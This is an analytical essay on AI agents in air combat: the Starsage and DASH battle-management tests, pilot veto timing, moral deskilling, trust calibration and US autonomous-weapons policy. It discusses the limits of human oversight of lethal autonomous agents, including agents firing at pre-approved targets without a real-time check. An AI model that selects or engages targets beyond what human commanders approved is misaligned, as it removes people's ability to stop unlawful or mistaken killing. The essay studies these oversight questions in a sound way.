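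In a joint exercise in August 2025, the Air Force and Navy tested software in the role of the officer who normally directs fighters by radio. Pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s talked to Starsage, a system from Raft AI. According to Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon's groundbreaking test*, the pilots first reported in, and Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne. When the pilots later asked about threats, it described a single group of five enemy aircraft.

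The headline overstates the exchanges it describes. Starsage gave the pilots information, but the report has no example of it choosing a target or deciding whether to attack. Its sensor feed was simulated, so it did not have to work out which real radar contacts were enemies. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could tell Starsage to request human direction.

Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, said the system cut decision time from minutes to seconds. She has an interest in saying so, and the claim needs testing against human officers doing the same task. She also pointed out that a human air battle manager serves several pilots, while each pilot can have his own Starsage. Pilots would no longer have to wait for a busy officer, but the copies would have to share a plan, or two of them might send their pilots after the same enemy and leave another unopposed.

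The Air Force tested harder decisions in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, in 2025, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Their solutions were about as accurate as people's, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

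That is about 300 solutions per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them. The software therefore has to choose a few to show him, which makes part of the decision for him. If it ranks plans by how many enemy aircraft they destroy, he may never see the one that best protects the tanker.

The third experiment, in September 2025, compared whole plans of action. People took about 19 minutes to make a plan, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. AI took less than a minute, and the best systems reached 97 percent, according to Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. However, these were the best of several AI tools, and Air Force training did not typically cover the scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). People might do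 much better in a battle they had trained for. Even so, the result seriously challenges the idea that people should keep doing the planning because they are better at it.

### What remains for the pilot

If AI flies the aircraft and plans the battle, the pilot could still approve or reject its plans. Suppose 97 of 100 plans are sound, and a pilot with little time rejects two of the three bad ones and about ten of the good ones. The veto is worthwhile if a bad plan would shoot down a friendly airliner and a needless rejection only causes a short delay, but not if the delay usually leads to the loss of an aircraft. The case for a veto therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes the AI makes as well as how many.

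Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) warns that faster decisions risk removing strategic judgment. A pilot with ten seconds to approve a plan can check whether it sends a drone toward a friendly aircraft, but he probably can't work out whether another plan would be better. Mishra said humans should always be in the loop for life-or-death decisions. In air combat, that could mean approving almost every plan, which would sacrifice much of the speed she was offering.

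People could also continue to choose the aims. In the tanker example, software might calculate that keeping the second drone near the tanker gives the tanker a 90 percent chance of survival and the pilot a 60 percent chance, while sending it to help the pilot reverses those odds. Someone still has to decide how much risk the pilot should take to protect the tanker's crew, and a commander could do so before takeoff for the situations he can foresee.

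A person has to be available during the battle for situations he can't foresee, but he doesn't have to be in a fighter. An air battle manager could do it from the ground. The pilot's main advantage is his shorter radio link to the drones, which is a reason to have someone nearby who can change the aims, even if AI does both the flying and the planning.

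## Whether the new role keeps the pilot's skill and judgment

If people stay in air combat mainly to choose its aims and catch the machine's mistakes, they will need good judgment. Handing the flying to AI might give pilots more time to use that judgment, or it might take away the practice that builds it. No published study has followed pilots from the old job into the new one, so both views rely on philosophical argument, interviews and pilots' expectations.

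### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of moral skill through lack of practice "moral deskilling". *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) takes the idea from studies of factories, where automated tools had devalued machinists' skills. Following Aristotle, Vallor argues that a person becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first guided by someone already honest, until he can judge whom to tell, when and how much. Soldiers develop restraint in a similar way, by deciding when to use force and learning from the results, and they lose that practice if machines make the decisions.

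Vallor thinks this would be a loss even if the machines decided well. She grants, for the sake of argument, that they might make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. But people have to apply the rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom soldiers may use force, and someone must be able to interpret those rules in unforeseen cases. She also thinks moral skill is part of what separates a soldier from a mercenary.

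The opposing claim is that supervising machines builds new skills, and Vallor accepts that this can happen. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and she calls deskilling "an empirical question" that depends on how people use a technology. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, adds that technology could help people regain or improve moral skills, though she thought market and cultural forces were not encouraging this. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is more pessimistic and expects autonomous weapons to make soldiers slack off until they lose virtues they used to acquire on the job. This prediction needs evidence from soldiers who have worked with such weapons.

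### What a battle manager could learn

ACE's division of labor supports the optimists' case fairly well. The moral choices in air combat are mostly about whether an aircraft is an enemy, whether to attack it, and what the attack would risk, and seldom about how tightly to turn. In principle, then, the pilot would keep the decisions that Vallor cares about and have more time for them.

Suppose the third aircraft heading for the tanker might be an airliner off course. A pilot in a hard turn can do little to find out, but one whose jet is flying itself could compare the aircraft's speed and height with an airliner's, ask a drone for a closer look, and hold fire in the meantime. If he did this often in training and discussed his choices afterward, he would probably get better at it.

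In *Is technology replacing pilots?* (Phippen, 2021), Major Creighton Moorman, a B-1 bomber pilot, described a milder version of this change. He said technology removes "simple, mundane tasks" and lets aviators make better-informed decisions about complex ones. Most large aircraft once needed a flight engineer to monitor the engines and other systems, but the pilot can now do that while flying. This is a precedent for giving pilots a wider job, but it did not require them to stop flying.

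Vallor replies that approving or vetoing a machine's decisions takes a much narrower set of skills than making them. She expected supervisors to oversee dozens or even hundreds of machines, with perhaps less freedom to decide than an air traffic controller has. Her description doesn't fit ACE's plan very well, since the pilot would supervise a few drones and choose the targets himself. It would fit much better if software also proposed the targets, as AI battle-management tools could. With ten seconds per plan, the pilot would then get little practice at anything except approval.

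### What he could lose

Vallor also argues that to be qualified to overrule the machine, a supervisor must have made the same kind of decision many times and been corrected by people who were already good at it. Once machines make all such decisions, nobody gets that experience.

ACE's own experiments offer some support for this. The pilot who stopped a fight too early in the Iowa simulator did so because he saw the enemy starting to turn toward him. He could recognize the maneuver because he knew how to fly a fighter. But the pilots in those experiments had all learned to fly without an AI agent, so the results provide little evidence of how well someone who had never fought a dogfight could supervise one.

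Air battle managers learn to direct air battles without first becoming dogfighters. But they direct pilots, who can question a bad order or report something the radar missed. A person directing AI agents may have to notice such problems himself.

As the AI improves, pilots get less practice at catching its mistakes. If a pilot watches 200 mock fights a year and the agent makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of them, he sees four mistakes a year. If engineers cut the rate to 0.2 percent, he sees one every two and a half years, and he may have forgotten the last one by then. Instructors could partly solve this by planting mistakes in a simulator, much as the Iowa researchers set up some fights to go badly. Vallor doubts that simulators have enough "moral gravity" to produce real virtue. She may be right, but nobody dies in a mock dogfight either, so the same objection applies to the way fighter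 pilots already train.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, rejects the assumption that only war can teach soldiers to act well in war. If that were true, most modern soldiers would have too little experience of war to become virtuous, and civilians would have no basis for judging their own armed forces. Hovd's main example, whom Vallor also admires, is Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed people. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and to his involvement in the scouts and the Episcopal church. Hovd argues that someone with that background could bring the same character to supervising autonomous weapons.

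This is a good reply to the claim that pilots would lose their sense of right and wrong, but it is less convincing about whether they could act on that sense. Thompson was flying over the village, so he could see what the soldiers were doing and land in their way. A battle manager of equally good character might see only a symbol on a map.

Hovd retells another case in which seeing the person mattered, from former Army Ranger Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of about five or six herded goats near Scharre's sniper team while acting as a lookout for the Taliban. She was a lawful target under the laws of war, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A display label of "enemy spotter" would have been correct but would have left out the most important fact, that she was a child.

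Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to happen to institutions than to individuals, because technology changes what an institution can do. In a squadron, for example, commanders might stop discussing a decision to shoot because no pilot made it, or treat every veto as a failure to trust the AI. Pilots with good values could then make worse decisions. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, makes a broader objection. It questions whether deskilling is the right concept and criticizes the habit of treating "the warrior" and "the soldier" as the same. The distinction is useful for ACE because a pilot could lose a warrior's skill at single combat and still be good at a soldier's duty to follow the law of war.

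Vallor's preferred remedy is to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate and leads to morally intolerable mistakes. Dogfighting doesn't clearly qualify, since a pilot who loses to a better dogfighter has made no moral mistake. She would also use AI to inform soldiers about morally important features of the battlefield and give them feedback on their decisions. Such a tool is closer to an AI adviser than to ACE, although a battle manager could use one too.

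### The air bag

Peter Hancock compares a dogfighting agent to an air bag, which raises a harder problem for supervision. A driver has no time to approve an air bag's deployment, so he is not really supervising it. Engineers decide beforehand how severe a crash must be to trigger the air bag, test it, and investigate if it fails.

A pilot could control an agent in a similar way. Before a fight, he would choose the target, the area and the conditions under which the agent may shoot, and afterward he would review the results. This takes judgment, because he has to imagine what could go wrong, and pilots could improve this skill with practice.

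The comparison is limited because an air bag has one job, triggered by a crash that a sensor can measure, while an agent may have to tell an enemy from a friend when the enemy may be trying to deceive it. An air bag that inflates by mistake can injure the people in the car, but an agent that fires by mistake may kill people who never agreed to the risk. Advance approval is therefore much safer when the pilot has already identified the enemy than when the agent has to.

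Whether a pilot can veto a shot in time also depends on how fast the jets are closing. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulated gun worked at ranges of 500 to 3,000 feet. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cross that 2,500-foot span in 1.4 seconds. A pilot who needs a second and a half to recognize a mistake and press a switch cannot stop the shot, even if he is watching for nothing else. If the agent is instead closing from behind at 60 miles per hour, crossing the span takes 28 seconds, which makes a veto realistic.

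Vallor cites concerns that supervisors would have only a fraction of a second to veto a machine's decision, and that satellite delays would make remote supervision of air combat impossible. A battle manager flying near his drones avoids most of the satellite delay, but he is still limited by human reaction time. One reasonable compromise would be for the agent to ask permission to fire when the pilot has time to respond, and otherwise to fire only at targets he has already approved.

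### When more trust is the wrong goal

According to DARPA's program description, quoted in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025), ACE "seeks to increase trust in combat autonomy". SoarTech aimed to calibrate trust. Increasing trust serves both goals when pilots trust a good agent too little, which was roughly where the test pilots of the ground-collision system began.

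Raising trust and calibrating it conflict when pilots already trust the agent enough or too much. If a new display reveals an agent's weaknesses and pilots start switching it off before it loses, their trust has fallen but their decisions have improved. This should count as a success if the goal is calibrated trust, but it would count as a failure if progress is measured by rising trust. Engineers changed ACE's agents so often that the right amount of trust could fall suddenly.

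Officials and researchers can also come to treat caution as the problem. The Iowa student's wish to make the wary pilot less cautious was reasonable for that fight but would be dangerous as a general rule. Frank Kendall's willingness to trust the AI with weapons after an hour aboard showed much more confidence than the evidence supported.

A pilot deciding whether to kill may believe that the AI identifies enemies correctly 99 percent of the time, know that he manages only 95 percent, and still insist on deciding for himself because he thinks a person should answer for the death. Okamura and Yamada's method infers trust from whether a person uses the machine, so it would count his refusal as under-trust, even though he hasn't misjudged the AI, and might prompt him to hand over the decision. Whether he is right to refuse is a moral question that calibrating his trust can't answer, and reasonable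 people disagree about it, since his principle could lead to more deaths.

### What pilots say

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, a study based on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, offers the most direct evidence of how pilots think about these questions. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behavior, and an unethical act might not make them trust it less. Once they considered the machine mature, the same act would probably reduce their trust.

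This attitude is attractive because a pilot who feels responsible for an agent will probably supervise it more carefully. But it could lead him to forgive behavior that should have grounded the agent, and any harm the agent caused would be no less serious because its software was new. It is also unclear who decides when an agent is mature, since one that has flown for years may receive an update that makes it, in effect, a new agent.

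A pilot has less influence over an agent than a parent has over a child through years of raising them, because most of what the agent does depends on engineers the pilot may never meet. If the agent fires in a head-on pass, the pilot may feel responsible for a shot he had no time to stop.

To trust the machine again after an unethical act, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they worried that they might not be able to. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. Such a message would be worth very little without new test results. The study helps identify what pilots care about, but they were answering questions about imagined teammates, and 14 interviews cannot show how common each view is in the Air Force.

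Other pilots expect people to keep control of weapons while machines take over more of the flying. Colonel Geoffrey Steeves, a B-2 pilot, told Phippen that drones could eventually do reconnaissance or play the enemy in training largely autonomously. But he said neither the military nor society was ready to let computers alone make lethal decisions in strike missions. Moorman expected people to stay involved in such decisions for the foreseeable future.

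Lieutenant Colonel Dan Knerl, who also flew the B-2, recalled knowing that the computer would get him to a target a minute late. He said that when he stepped in, the result was better more often than not, though people tend to remember the times they were right. Supporters of human control want to keep this kind of judgment. Knerl also thought AI's first role after the AlphaDogfight Trials would be as a wingman. All three men flew bombers and spoke in 2021, before an AI agent had flown the X-62A, and none of them discussed losing their own skills.

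Moscioni, who trained as a Navy pilot on the EA-18G, an electronic-warfare jet, is more optimistic about the new role. He expects pilots with drones to have a better picture of the battle and fewer tasks competing for their attention. He also writes that pilots must be confident that a drone will attack the right aircraft and stay clear of friendly ones. Both benefits are still predictions, and Ichaso, the Spanish fighter pilot, expected more work. Pilots know the job better than most people who write about it, but they also have a stake in whether it survives.

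### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as quoted by First Amendment Watch, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

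The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the update, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the policy had not changed since 2012. Vallor was therefore too generous in 2013 when she described the directive as a commitment to reject fully autonomous targeting.

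Senator Gallego (2026) summarizes the directive as requiring procedures to make sure that weapons work as intended, operate only within a limited area, and let people terminate their use. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review for "urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

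For ACE, the important distinction is who selects the target. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. The weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if a pilot picks an enemy and the agent only maneuvers and fires at it, but autonomous if the agent can switch to a different enemy by itself. The directive allows both arrangements, and it barely covers agents that only fly the jet.

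That distinction becomes less clear when software recommends the target and a pilot approves it in a few seconds. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The policy would then cover AI battle managers as well as the drones they direct. The proposal is sensible because when a pilot approves whatever the software suggests, the software is in effect selecting the target.

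On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The 2023 wording therefore may not reflect what future pilots will have to do. Gallego asked the Secretary of Defense how he would reduce the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules that same month. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons would need a way for people to intervene, a manual-control fail-safe, adequate monitoring data for operators, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. These requirements would help a battle manager, and the records could give pilots the feedback that Vallor thinks moral skill depends on. But NOTUS's *The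 U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. A pilot could have all the required controls and still lack the time or experience to use them well.

In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Officials had promised that people would always oversee the use of weapons, and Strauss (2024), in *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?*, illustrates that promise with the X-62A's safety pilots. But those pilots were protecting the aircraft, and its weapons were simulated, so their record does not show whether a pilot would stop an unlawful shot.

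### What ACE's measures leave out

None of the measures that ACE has described publicly was a test of moral judgment. They mostly concern attention and reliance, although researchers could adapt some of them:

| Measure | What it can show | Bearing on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | When the pilot stops relying on the AI | Only if some fights give him a moral reason to stop it |
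| Cross-check ratio | How he divides his attention | None |
| Workload | How much mental effort he is making | Indirect, since an overloaded pilot has less time to think |
| Battle-management score | How well he does another task while AI flies | Only if the task includes deciding whether to attack |
| Trust questionnaire | How much he says he trusts the AI | Only if it asks what he would trust the AI to decide |

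In the Iowa simulator's game, every red aircraft was a target, so a pilot could get a perfect score without making any moral decisions.

A better test would include aircraft that a pilot should not attack, such as an airliner on an odd course or a friendly jet with a broken radio. Researchers could compare pilots who fly their own jets with pilots whose jets fly themselves, and count wrongful attacks and failures to stop a real enemy. If the second group made fewer mistakes of both kinds, that would be good evidence that freeing a pilot's attention improves his judgment.

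Testing for deskilling would take years. The Air Force could train some new pilots to dogfight in the usual way and others mainly to supervise agents, then test both groups at regular intervals with the same faulty agents and doubtful targets. The Air Force would need to start while it still has instructors who learned to dogfight.
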